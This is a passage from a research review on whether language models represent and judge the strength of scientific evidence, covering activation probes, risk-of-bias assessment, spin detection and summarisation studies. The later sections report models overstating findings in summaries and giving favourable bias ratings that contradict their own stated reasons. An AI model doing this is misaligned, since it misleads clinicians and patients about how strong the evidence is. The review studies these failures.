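The activations could still add some information despite that last result. A classifier can ignore extra information, so one that does worse with it must have fitted chance patterns in the training claims. A combination less prone to overfitting might have done better. Another test measured how often each score correctly ordered two claims with different grades. The lexical baseline did better by 8 to 9 points, whether the two claims used similar words or very different ones.

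A small part of the signal may not be lexical. After adjusting for the lexical baseline's score, the probe's score still had a rank correlation of 0.114 with the grade. The paper reports that this was not significant for any model, which is puzzling, because with 3,093 claims a correlation above about 0.035 would normally be significant. Still, the correlation is weak, and it could reflect features of wording that the baseline missed, such as word order.

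The results suggest that the probes detect something other than hedging. A classifier that used claim length, hedge density and word frequency scored an average of 11.3 points lower than the probes. After Tayebi Arasteh adjusted for those three features, the probe's score still had a rank correlation of 0.379 with the grade. Even the classifier's score probably comes partly from length rather than hedging, since the reversals have a median length of 130 words and claims from the other graded sources have medians of 9 to 22.

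A lexical signal can therefore come from words that express no doubt, such as "surface roughness," which suggests dentistry, or "screening," which suggests a preventive service. If dental trials tend to receive worse grades, a classifier can use dental vocabulary to predict a low grade without any information about how firmly the authors wrote. Of the three hypotheses about model confidence, these results best fit the one about other correlates and give little support to the one about wording.

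### New topics and new grading systems

Within a single source, where claims share a style, the median score fell to 59.9. This is above chance, but the drop suggests that much of the probe's success came from telling sources apart.

The arithmetic of the main score supports this. Reversals make up 77% of the claims graded high, and they are easy to recognise. One describes a trial of locked boxes for storing pesticides, reports that the boxes did not work, and ends by calling the result "a reversal". Only 77 test claims were graded high, but they determine a quarter of the score. If a probe identified the high grade almost perfectly, an overall score of 71.8 would mean an average of only about 62 on the other three grades.

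On clinical topics absent from the training data, the median score was 58.0, with a range from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the high scores to the overlap between topics and sources. When the strong claims on a topic come from one source and the weak ones from another, a probe that detects sources will score high on that topic.

For the last test, he trained each probe on two of the three grading systems (those of Trialstreamer and the two task forces) and tested it on the third. The median score was 52.0, slightly below the 53.1 from a control with shuffled labels, so what the probes had learned did not carry over to a new grading system.

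A probe could fail this demanding test for reasons unrelated to the model. When Trialstreamer was the test set, the two task forces supplied at most 346 claims for training, far fewer than the dimensions of a typical activation vector. The sources' grades also mean different things. Tayebi Arasteh converts the US Preventive Services Task Force's grade D to "very low", but the task force gives a D when it is at least moderately certain that a service has no net benefit or does harm. A model that represented evidence strength correctly would not represent the evidence behind a D as very weak.

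### What the Trialstreamer grades measure

Trialstreamer supplied 96% of the graded claims, so most of the results depend on how it assesses trials. In *Trialstreamer*, Marshall, Nye and colleagues (2020) describe a program that estimates the probability that a trial has a low risk of bias. They trained it on the titles and abstracts of trials that Cochrane reviewers had assessed by hand. The program counts single words and two- or three-word sequences, and its AUROC on new trials was 80.

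Most of the grades therefore come from a classifier that uses only words as input. The lexical baseline unsurprisingly did well, since it had to reproduce the output of another word-counting program, working from one sentence of the abstract instead of the whole. The labels contain little information about evidence beyond the words, so they would be unlikely to reveal a sophisticated representation of study quality even if a model had one.

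The grades are also relative. Most trials scored well, so Tayebi Arasteh graded the top quarter moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low. A large, careful trial could get a low grade because many others scored slightly better, which would not happen under GRADE.

The claims omit details needed to grade the evidence. A typical claim from Trialstreamer is one 22-word sentence that gives the main finding but not how the researchers assigned treatments or how many patients dropped out. An expert could not grade the evidence from that sentence without recognising the trial. Marshall and colleagues had indexed more than 670,000 trial reports by June 2020, with a median of 66 participants per trial, and a model is unlikely to have memorised the methods of many of them.

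The 122 claims from the US Preventive Services Task Force are better suited to testing what a model remembers. They name a service, such as screening for genital herpes, and contain no verb, hedge or result, so a model could grade them only if it had learned about the evidence or the recommendation in training. Tayebi Arasteh wrote all the claims from the Community Preventive Services Task Force as firm statements that a programme "is an effective community health intervention", including the 50 for which the panel had found insufficient evidence, so grade varies within this set while tone stays the same. Both sets are much smaller than the set of 19,870 claims from Trialstreamer.

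The study is strong evidence that probes can succeed for shallow reasons, but much weaker evidence that models have no deeper representation of evidence strength, because its claims and grades were unlikely to reveal one even if it existed.

### The grades that models stated

Tayebi Arasteh also asked each model to rate the evidence for each test claim as high, moderate, low or very low. Six of the 22 models gave no usable answers, mostly because they did not follow the format or chose one grade nearly every time. The others had a median accuracy of 22.2%. When the models were given eight examples first, the median among those with usable answers was 21.8%. Random guessing would give 25%, and the probes reached about 47%. He concludes that the models' internal states contain a signal about evidence strength that does not appear in their answers.

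The comparison favors the probes because they were trained on thousands of graded claims and could learn that "low" was the most common grade. The models had no such information, and the eight examples included two of each grade, which suggested that the grades were equally common. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 have a low grade, so a program that always answered "low" would be right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the median probe.

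The models' low accuracy is also weaker evidence against them than it seems. Under GRADE, "moderate" is a sensible answer for a sentence that reports one randomised trial and gives no details, but the dataset labels three-quarters of these claims low or very low. A model that always answered "moderate" would score 24.6%.

Rank correlation is a fairer measure because a classifier can't score well on it just by favoring common grades. The probes' scores had a median correlation of 0.342 with the grades, while the models' stated grades had a correlation of −0.034 without examples and 0.075 with them, so grade frequencies don't explain the gap. But the probes were trained to predict Trialstreamer's relative scores, while the models were asked about the strength of evidence. A fair test would give a model the same training as the probe, for example by fine-tuning it to state the grades, or would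 use claims that experts had graded from the full evidence.

The result still matters to anyone who plans to ask a model for an evidence grade, because when these models were given a bare sentence, they produced grades that looked informative but were almost unrelated to the labels. All of them were open models, and the strongest current models may do better.

### Separating grade from truth

A probe for evidence strength might instead detect whether a claim is true, because well-supported claims are usually true. In the full set of claims, the direction the probe learned for grade also predicted truth, with an AUROC of 84.2. To separate the two properties, Tayebi Arasteh built a smaller set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade (2,000 of each at low grade and 117 of each at high grade). On this set, the grade direction predicted truth no better than chance (AUROC 50.4).

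He also reports that the directions for grade and truth were at right angles. This adds little evidence, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle. In the full set of claims, the angle was 89.3 degrees even though the direction for one property predicted the other property well.

The smaller set has its own confound, because nearly all its low-grade claims came from Evidence Inference, a collection of trial findings, while its high-grade claims came from the reversals and the task forces. The probe separated the grades with an AUROC of 99.9. That is far too high for a property as subtle as evidence strength, which suggests that the probe detected the source instead. The experiment therefore shows that a direction separating sources does not predict truth. The medical reversals show that grade and truth are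 different properties, but it is unclear whether these models represent them separately.

Within the low-grade claims, where most of the text came from one source, probes for truth had a median AUROC of 58.5. Many of the false claims were exact opposites of real findings. For example, if a trial found that vitamin A raised iron levels, the false claim was that it lowered them. The test used only 34 claims, so the score is imprecise.

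### Steering the models and flagging weak claims

Steering tests whether the information a probe finds affects what the model does. The researcher adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the model's activations while the model generates text, and checks whether the output changes as expected. If the grade direction represented evidence strength and the model used it, pushing activations towards "high" should make the model sound more certain.

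Tayebi Arasteh pushed the activations of six models along the grade direction and, as a control, in random directions. He measured certainty from the probabilities the models gave to words expressing it. The grade direction raised certainty more than random directions did in three models and less in the other three, and the average difference was not significant (P = .39).

We would expect this failure if the direction mostly reflects the vocabulary of different sources, since making a sentence look more like a task-force report wouldn't necessarily make a model more certain. Steering is also unreliable in general. The model might still use evidence strength in a form this direction doesn't capture.

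He also trained probes to flag claims with low or very low grades, so that a person could check them. The median AUROC was 69.2 and the median accuracy was 70.6%. But 72.9% of the test claims had one of those grades, so flagging every claim would have been more accurate. The probes are useful for ranking claims when reviewers have time to check only some of them, but a simple text classifier ranked them about as well without access to a model's activations.

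### Model size and vector width

The probes did not improve with model size. Tayebi Arasteh tested six Qwen3 models trained in a similar way, and the smallest gave the best score. He suggests that the internal states of small models stay close to the text's wording, so a linear probe can easily find lexical cues, while larger models transform the text more.

A simpler explanation may be the number of weights in each probe. Larger models usually have longer activation vectors, so their probes have more weights to fit with the same number of claims. A probe for four grades has about 4,100 weights in the smallest Qwen3 model and about 20,500 in the 14-billion-parameter one, which is more than the number of training claims. Extra weights make it easier to fit chance patterns. The vector lengths in the table come from the models' published specifications, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026)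 gives the same length for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Qwen3 model | Numbers in each vector | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1,024 | 75.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 2,048 | 75.1 |
| 4 billion | 2,560 | 73.4 |
| 8 billion | 4,096 | 71.8 |
| 14 billion | 5,120 | 70.4 |
| 32 billion | 5,120 | 72.5 |

Scores fell each time the vectors got longer. The last two models had vectors of the same length, but the larger model had more than twice as many parameters and scored 2.1 points higher. We would expect this if vector length, rather than model size, weakened the probes. This is only one comparison, though, and the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap.

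Other models fit the explanation less well. The vectors in Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 numbers, twice as many as in Llama 3.1 8B, but the 70B model's probe scored higher (72.7 against 71.3). Gemma 2 9B and 27B scored almost the same. Perhaps increasing a model's scale raises the score while lengthening its vectors lowers it, and the balance between these effects differs between model families. These comparisons also undermine the claim that larger models do worse in general, since the clearest decline occurs within the Qwen3 models.

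Research on other properties shows that probes trained on long vectors need a lot of data. *Before the Choice* (2026) used vectors of 5,376 numbers, and one probe's score rose from 0.39 to 0.75 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 852. With enough data, probes can work better on larger models. Wu and Wei trained truth probes on a million labels, and the error (100 minus the AUROC) fell from 18 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 5.6 in the largest. Probes on the larger models also needed fewer labels to get near their best score, despite the longer vectors, so vector length alone does not make a probe fail.

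In the study by Haller and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested, was the least robust to altered statements when they used a neural network as the probe. But when they asked the models whether each statement was true and used the probability of that answer, larger models were slightly more robust. The larger model may have handled the changes well while the probe worked poorly on the model's longer vectors.

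Tayebi Arasteh could test the role of vector length by compressing every model's vectors to the same size before fitting the probes, or by tuning how strongly each probe penalises large weights instead of using one fixed penalty for all the models, as he did. If the smallest model's advantage then disappeared, it would not have been due to scale.

### Scientific quality and sparse autoencoders

A probe combines thousands of numbers into one score, so it is hard to tell what the score depends on. In *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?*, McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which makes this easier to inspect. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, which researchers identify by looking at the texts that activate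 the feature most.

McCoubrey and colleagues used 38,639 computer science papers and two Gemma 2 models. For each paper, the model wrote a three-sentence summary, and the researchers averaged the activity of about 16,000 features across the summary. They then trained decision trees, which classify a paper through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. The trees separated the top quarter of papers from the bottom quarter on three measures: citations, journal rank and journal h-index (a measure of how many highly cited articles the journal publishes). Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For comparison, the researchers trained BERT, an older language model, to make the same predictions from text.

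| Measure | Decision trees | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 67.9% | 65.2% |
| Journal rank | 74.6% | 80.8% |
| Journal h-index | 73.1% | 82.7% |

The features the trees used are more informative than the trees' accuracy. The features used to predict citations included ones for literature reviews and fashionable technologies such as big data and cloud computing. Many of those used to predict journal rank concerned subject areas, including mobile networks, electricity grids and computer vision. Others concerned academic language or methods, such as clinical trials and statistical terms. Some features had no clear meaning, and none of the descriptions mentions hedges or boosters.

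McCoubrey and colleagues interpret the features for methods as a sign that the models associate rigour with quality. The papers' topics could explain these features equally well. In a collection of computer science papers, a mention of a randomised trial may only show that a paper is about health, and health papers appear in different journals from papers on electricity grids. The measures are also poor substitutes for study quality. Literature reviews attract citations because they are useful to other authors, and journal rank has the same weakness as impact factor.

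The study did not control for wording, and it neither reworded the papers nor compared papers on the same topic. The comparison with BERT shows how well a text classifier can do, but it does not separate topic, style and content, because BERT can use all three. The features also describe summaries that the model wrote, so they may reflect what the model included or left out. The study identifies features that help predict a paper's prestige, but it does not show whether any of them respond to the strength of the paper's evidence.

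### Minimal pairs for evidence strength

A better test could use minimal pairs, as Wu and Wei did for truth. A researcher could write many pairs of abstracts like those in the two-by-two design, with the same wording but different evidence. A probe trained on these pairs could not use source, topic or tone to tell the abstracts apart.

The probe could still rely on single words such as "randomised". For one of their datasets, Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing on one side of the pairs and put them on the other side in later pairs. Similarly, some abstracts about weak studies could state that the researchers "had planned a randomised trial" but could not carry it out, and some could report 12,000 patients but no comparison group. The person training the probe could then test it on a flaw absent from its training data, such as heavy dropout.

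The same probe could also measure the effect of tone. If its score fell when only the conclusion's wording changed, from "reduces deaths" to "may reduce deaths", the probe's direction would reflect wording as well as evidence. Steering along a direction that passed all these tests would be far more informative than steering along one learned from differences in style between databases.

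## Tests of models as judges of study quality

A probe can find information that a model never uses in its answers. A more direct test is to ask the model to judge a study's quality. Most of these tests use Cochrane's tools for rating risk of bias in randomised trials, because published reviews already contain human ratings for comparison.

### One risk-of-bias assessment

Cochrane's current tool, RoB 2, divides bias into five domains. In each domain, an assessor answers "signalling questions" about the trial with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". Fixed rules then convert the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk".

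Suppose a trial randomly assigns 200 people with back pain to a new drug or a placebo, and reports less pain in the drug group after 12 weeks.

| Domain | Facts about the trial | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | A computer generated the sequence, and a central office hid it from recruiting staff | Low |
| Departures from the planned treatment | The tablets looked identical, and the analysis kept every patient in the assigned group | Low |
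| Missing outcome data | 40 patients, mostly on the drug, left because their pain had not improved | High |
| Measurement of the outcome | Patients who did not know their treatment filled in the same questionnaire | Low |
| Selection of the reported result | The pain score and analysis match the plan registered before the trial | Low |

To judge missing data, the assessor first asks whether nearly all patients provided data. Because 20% did not, the assessor then asks whether there is evidence that the result was unbiased anyway. There is none, so the next question is whether a patient's pain could have affected whether they stayed. It could have, and it likely did, because patients gave pain as their reason for leaving. These answers lead to a rating of high risk of bias. If nearly all patients had stayed, the assessor would have skipped every question after the first.

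The overall rating is generally that of the worst domain, so this trial has a high risk of bias despite four good ratings.

An abstract might say only that the trial was randomised and double-blind and that the drug reduced pain. An assessor needs the methods section to learn how staff hid the allocation sequence, and usually the results section to learn why patients left. Judging the last domain also requires the registered plan.

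### Early results and the word "random"

*Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Lai, Ge and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT and Claude in 2023 by giving them the text of 30 trials and a ten-domain version of Cochrane's older risk-of-bias tool. ChatGPT's judgments matched the consensus of three experts 84.5% of the time, and Claude's matched it 89.5% of the time.

ChatGPT and Claude were both at least 90% accurate on blinding, which papers often state outright. They were much worse at detecting problems with missing data. ChatGPT caught 17% of the high-risk cases and Claude 42%, although their overall accuracy in that domain was 78% and 83%. About 80% of the cases were low risk, so a rater who always answered "low" would have done about as well.

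The models also gave ratings that contradicted their own reasons. In 30 of their 38 errors about how researchers had generated the random sequence, the models gave a correct reason, for example that the paper did not describe the method. The prompt told them to answer "probably no" in that situation, but they answered "probably yes", which counts as low risk. Lai and colleagues suggest that the word "random" led the models to give a favourable rating. That would be an effect of wording on appraisal, but all 30 papers assessed described randomised trials, so there were none without the word for comparison.

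### Agreement on risk-of-bias ratings

Percentage agreement is misleading when one rating is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave GPT-4o only the methods sections of 75 trials. Its overall ratings matched those in Cochrane reviews for 50.7% of trials, compared with 37.1% expected by chance, so kappa was about 0.22. The Cochrane reviewers had rated 53 of the 75 trials as high risk, so a rater who always answered "high" would have matched them 70.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

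Other studies gave the models more of each paper. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) tested o3-mini-high, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) tested the larger o3. The last column of the table, calculated from each study's counts, shows how well a rater would do by always giving the most common rating.

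| Study | Model | Ratings compared | Agreement with humans | Commonest rating every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | Overall, 75 trials | 50.7% | 70.7% |
| Huang, Lai and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Overall, 20 trials | 65% | 75% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | Overall, 50 trials | 46% | 48% |
| Lai, Lin and Liu | o3-mini-high | Low or not low in each domain, 29 trials | 73.1% and 75.9% (two runs) | 78.6% |

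None of the models beat the constant answer, but they had some ability to tell trials apart, which a constant answer cannot do. For o3, kappa was 0.23 against a panel of three reviewers (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.43).

People often disagree about these ratings too. In the study by Gandhi and colleagues, the panel agreed with the original reviewers on 54% of trials (κ = 0.36). Rose and colleagues cite estimates of human agreement from 16% to 81%. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites a study of experienced reviewers using RoB 2 that found an overall kappa of 0.16. Low agreement with a single set of human ratings is therefore weak evidence that a model appraises trials worse than people do.

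The models erred in different directions. The o3 model rated 34% of trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the review authors. GPT-4o was more lenient, and rated 25 of the 53 high-risk trials as low or unclear risk. But it had no results sections, so it often would have lacked the number of patients who had dropped out.

Tests on observational studies have produced higher agreement. *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* tested three models on 30 studies and reported accuracies of 80.8% to 83.3%. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026), raters including ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed on 85.0% of items from STROBE, a reporting checklist. The models matched the human reviewers perfectly on standard formatting but less well on complex methods. Even perfect agreement on such a checklist would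 not show that a model can judge quality, because authors can describe a poor method clearly.

### Whether ratings follow from detailed answers

A model could give the right rating for the wrong reasons, or answer the detailed questions well and then ignore its answers. Lai, Lin and Liu found that in 55 of 74 disagreements with human reviewers, the model had extracted the same facts as the reviewers but drawn a different conclusion.

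*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, LogiMed-RoB, to test this link. Ten models answered all 22 signalling questions for each of 626 assessments and rated each domain and the trial overall. The researchers checked whether the models skipped the right questions, whether the domain ratings followed from the answers, and whether the overall rating matched the worst domain. The table shows how often six of the models passed each check for a whole assessment.

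| Model | Questions | All five domains | Overall rating | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 46.8% | 99.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.6% | 38.9% | 94.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 31.7% | 100% | 29.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 84.0% | 28.1% | 96.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.7% | 37.1% | 100% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |

These checks measure consistency, so a model could pass all of them with factually wrong answers. The models applied the simple rule for the overall rating almost perfectly, and most failures were in the domain ratings.

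The benchmark may exaggerate those failures. In one example, patients and staff knew who got which treatment, but the trial itself caused no departures from the planned care, and the analysis was appropriate. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the domain low risk. Huang, Tang and colleagues count this as an error because their rules give "some concerns". Cochrane's published algorithm gives low risk for these answers, so the model appears to be right.

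If the benchmark applies this rule throughout, it could greatly affect the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating followed from its answers 58.5% of the time in this domain and 88% to 99% of the time in the others. Its failure rates in the other four domains add up to 20.4%, so all four ratings must have followed from its answers in at least 79% of assessments, compared with the headline figure of 45.1%.

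Reviewers could avoid inconsistent ratings by having a program apply the rules to the model's answers. With this method, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with experts on domain ratings rose from 67.9% to 70.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 36.8% to 57.7%, but the paper's separate counts of right and wrong ratings imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate without the rules. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain. Huang, Lai and colleagues found that the same approach raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreement on one group of 20 trials from 70% to 90%, but human reviewers had rated all 20 as high risk.

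LogiMed-RoB also tests whether models base their ratings on the right passages. Each model picked sentences from an excerpt and rated the risk of bias. Huang, Tang and colleagues compared the model's sentences with those chosen by experts. Between 32% and 48% of all answers were "blind guesses", in which the rating was correct but the sentences did not closely match the experts'.

The label "guess" can be unfair. In one case about missing data, the experts chose a sentence giving the number of patients the researchers planned to recruit. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead chose sentences about how the researchers had filled in missing data and which patients they had analysed. These seem more relevant, but the benchmark counts the answer as a guess.

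### Ratings of evidence strength

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports closer agreement on a broader question. GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash read 24 full papers on whether a virus similar to one found in mice causes breast cancer. Three experts, from a pool of seven, also read each paper. The models and experts rated the strength of each paper's evidence from 1 to 5.

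Most of the models' ratings matched the experts' consensus or differed from it by one level. The Gemini models tended to be slightly more generous than the experts, and GPT-5 slightly stricter. When the researchers repeated eight questions about two of the papers 30 times, GPT-5 gave the same answer 92.3% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of expert-level appraisal than it seems, because on a five-point scale a rater who always answered 3 would be within one level of every 2, 3 and 4. The researchers also tested each model by adding its rating to those of the three experts and checking whether average disagreement changed. Four raters form six pairs, and three contain only experts, so a poor model has less effect on the average. The paper reports no significant difference on this question, although its P value of .0197 is below the usual threshold of .05. Even a non-significant result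 would not show that models and experts were equivalent.

The models also missed specific flaws. A human evaluator had found 13 contradictions within the papers, such as inconsistent descriptions of the mice. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found one each when they read the full papers, and the other two models found none. When the researchers supplied only the relevant sections, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. The researchers attribute the earlier misses to the length of the full papers. The extracts also spared the models from having to find the relevant sections, which a reader appraising a new paper would have to do.

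A model can therefore match experts' scores without identifying the flaws in a paper. It might instead follow the authors' own account of their work, since full papers often include a paragraph on limitations and a cautious or confident conclusion. The study did not remove these passages. Ratings that stayed the same without them would be better evidence that the models had judged the methods themselves.

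### Detecting spin

Perlis used GPT-4 Turbo to look for spin in 663 psychiatric abstracts. It flagged 296 (44.6%), including 66 of 134 abstracts of meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies. In an earlier test on 60 abstracts, each scored four times, 95.8% of its answers were correct.

Perlis cites the 2014 experiment on clinicians as the source of the test abstracts. They are almost certainly the 30 pairs from cancer trials that Yun and colleagues also used, and GPT-4 Turbo may have seen them in training. Since only the spun versions came from published abstracts, a model that recognised published text could have told the two versions apart without detecting spin. The 2014 experiment masked drug names, which would have made recognition harder but not impossible.

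The test abstracts also came from a different specialty, and the models that Yun and colleagues tested detected spin less accurately outside cancer research. A better check of the psychiatric results would use psychiatric abstracts labeled by human raters and published after the model's training data ended.

*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* reports an indirect test of how well models judge study quality. The researchers asked three GPT models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome, and varied how much of the abstract the models could read. The table shows the models' accuracy.

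| Text supplied | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 87% | 87% | 92% |
| Methods and conclusions | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Methods, results and conclusions | 90% | 94% | 97% |
| Title and full abstract | 90% | 93% | 97% |

If a model wrongly classifies a trial as successful after reading the conclusions but classifies it correctly after reading the whole abstract, the conclusions may contain spin. This happened with o1 for ten trials. Six of the conclusions did not mention the primary outcome, and one reported an improvement only in a subgroup. Another mixed primary and secondary outcomes without saying which was which. The other two clearly stated which treatment had done better, but o1 did not identify it as the comparison treatment. The method therefore finds unclear writing as well as spin. It would miss any spin that did not change the model's answer, or that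 affected the whole abstract.

One step in detecting switched outcomes is deciding whether a planned outcome and a reported one are the same. Ajdovec and colleagues tested four open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on this step. The best combination of three models classified about 90% of the 2,496 test pairs correctly, but always answering "different" would have been correct for nearly 79%.

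Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged matches that were real with the share of real matches it found, was 0.78 out of 1. Earlier researchers reported 0.87 to 0.90 for BERT models trained specifically for this task, but their data included duplicate pairs, which probably made the task easier. More than half of the language models' explanations were useful, and about one in ten contained invented details. To detect a switched outcome in a real paper, a system would also have to find both outcomes in the text.

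### Bare claims, abstracts and full papers

A model cannot judge methods it has not read or memorised. When Tayebi Arasteh asked models to grade the evidence for single sentences, the models' grades were almost unrelated to the labels. An abstract is enough for some questions, such as whether a trial met its primary outcome, which o1 answered correctly for 97% of the cancer trials. Judging risk of bias requires more detail, and even models given the full report agreed only modestly with human reviewers.

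These studies used different models, questions and labels, so they do not show how much the extra text helps. To measure this, researchers would have to give one model the same trials as bare claims, abstracts and full papers. The missed contradictions suggest that more text may not always help.

Tests on single trials also do not show whether a model can grade a body of evidence, because risk of bias is only one of the reasons for lowering a GRADE rating. To test the rest, researchers could give a model all the trials on one outcome and compare its decision about each reason with that of human reviewers. If they compared only the final grades, they could miss errors that cancel out.

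Statements from IPCC reports could provide a similar test outside medicine. A researcher would delete the confidence level, such as "medium confidence", from a statement and ask a model to supply it. The reports are public, so a correct guess might come from memory. Using statements published after the model's training ended would reduce this problem, but the wording of the rest of the sentence could still reveal the answer.

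### Appraisal on request and ordinary answers

A prompt that asks a model to appraise a study makes clear that quality matters, and often includes the right questions to consider. Someone who asks whether a drug will help their back gives no such guidance, so a model that can find the flaw in a trial may still answer as if the flaw were not there.

Models have identified problems in a text and then failed to account for them in their ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin in nearly all the cancer abstracts but still rated treatments more favourably when spin was present. In the 2024 study by Lai and colleagues, models reported that a paper lacked essential details but rated it as having a low risk of bias in the same answer.

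To test whether a model's appraisal of a study affects its ordinary answers, an experimenter would need to change the study's quality and keep everything else the same. A correlation across real papers would not be enough, because confident wording could raise both the model's quality ratings and its confidence in the treatment, even if the model never used its appraisal.

Using the back-pain trial as an example, an experimenter could write two versions of the paper with the same abstract, main result and conclusion. Almost everyone completes the trial in one version, while 40% of patients leave in the other, mostly because the drug has not helped them. In separate conversations, the model would rate the risk of bias and answer an ordinary question, such as how likely the drug is to relieve a patient's pain. The table shows invented results for two models.

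| Version of the trial | Risk of bias, both models | Confidence in the drug, model A | Confidence in the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost everyone stays | Low | 80% | 80% |
| 40% leave | High | 79% | 50% |

Both models can identify the flaw when asked, but only model B's ordinary answer reflects it. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the trial's city, would show whether model B's confidence falls after any edit. Experts could answer the same ordinary question to indicate how much the flaw should lower confidence.

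In a further condition, the model would appraise the trial before answering the question in the same conversation. If model A's confidence fell only in this condition, the model would be able to appraise the trial but need a prompt to use that skill. The experimenter could repeat the test with other flaws, including some missing from standard checklists, to see whether the link depends on familiar warning signs.

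## AI-assisted summaries and reviews of research

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, judges their quality and combines their results. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) cite an average of 67 weeks to complete one, so review teams have a strong reason to hand some of the work to language models. However, a flaw that a model finds when judging a study's quality can still be missing from the final summary.

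### One trial's path through a review

The invented back-pain trial described earlier has a high risk of bias because 40 of its 200 patients left when their pain did not improve. Suppose the abstract leaves this out and calls the drug "an effective new treatment". The table shows how wording could replace evidence if a review team used a model at every step.

| Step | What should decide the outcome | How wording could decide it instead |
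|---|---|---|
| Search | Whether the trial tested the drug for back pain | The abstract repeats the phrasing of the question, so the tool ranks it first |
| Selection | Whether the design and patients meet the review's criteria | The title contains "randomised", so the model does not check how staff assigned treatments |
| Extraction | The planned primary outcome and the number of patients with data | The model copies the result that the abstract emphasises and misses the 40 patients |
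| Appraisal | The answers to each question about bias | "Double-blind" reassures the model about the whole trial |
| Synthesis | The results of all the trials, weighted and graded | The model counts firm conclusions |
| Summary | The GRADE rating | "Probably reduces" becomes "reduces" |

An early error can make later steps go wrong even if the model carries them out perfectly. If the extraction form omits the 40 patients, a model that appraises the trial from the form cannot find the flaw. The team then has no reason to lower the GRADE rating, and the standard sentence for the higher rating is too strong.

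Models seem best suited to selecting studies. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, report that models now find at least as many relevant studies as human reviewers, though they also include more irrelevant ones. A short summary is enough here, because the reader only needs to decide whether to open the paper. Spitale and Germani warn that someone may later reuse the same summary in a guideline, where the details it omits matter. They present this as a prediction, since no one has yet tracked a machine-written summary between uses.

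Some tools check whether an answer matches its sources but not whether those sources are good evidence. In *Introducing Answered with Evidence*, Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues (2025) give an answer a green badge if the retrieved text directly addresses the question and the answer adds nothing to that text. They describe green answers as high-confidence and based on well-established evidence, but none of their three criteria concerns study quality. An accurate summary of the ginger study, which had 18 patients and no comparison group, could get a green badge.

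### Summaries that broaden a finding

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. The study looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion: applying it to a whole group instead of the people studied, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. In one trial, weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and left out the dose and the 26-week period.

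The table shows how often the six newest models broadened or narrowed the conclusions of 100 medical abstracts. The accuracy prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Broadened, simple prompt | Narrowed, simple prompt | Broadened, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 2 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 3 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 3 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | 5 | Not tested |
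| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | 2 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 3 | 8 |

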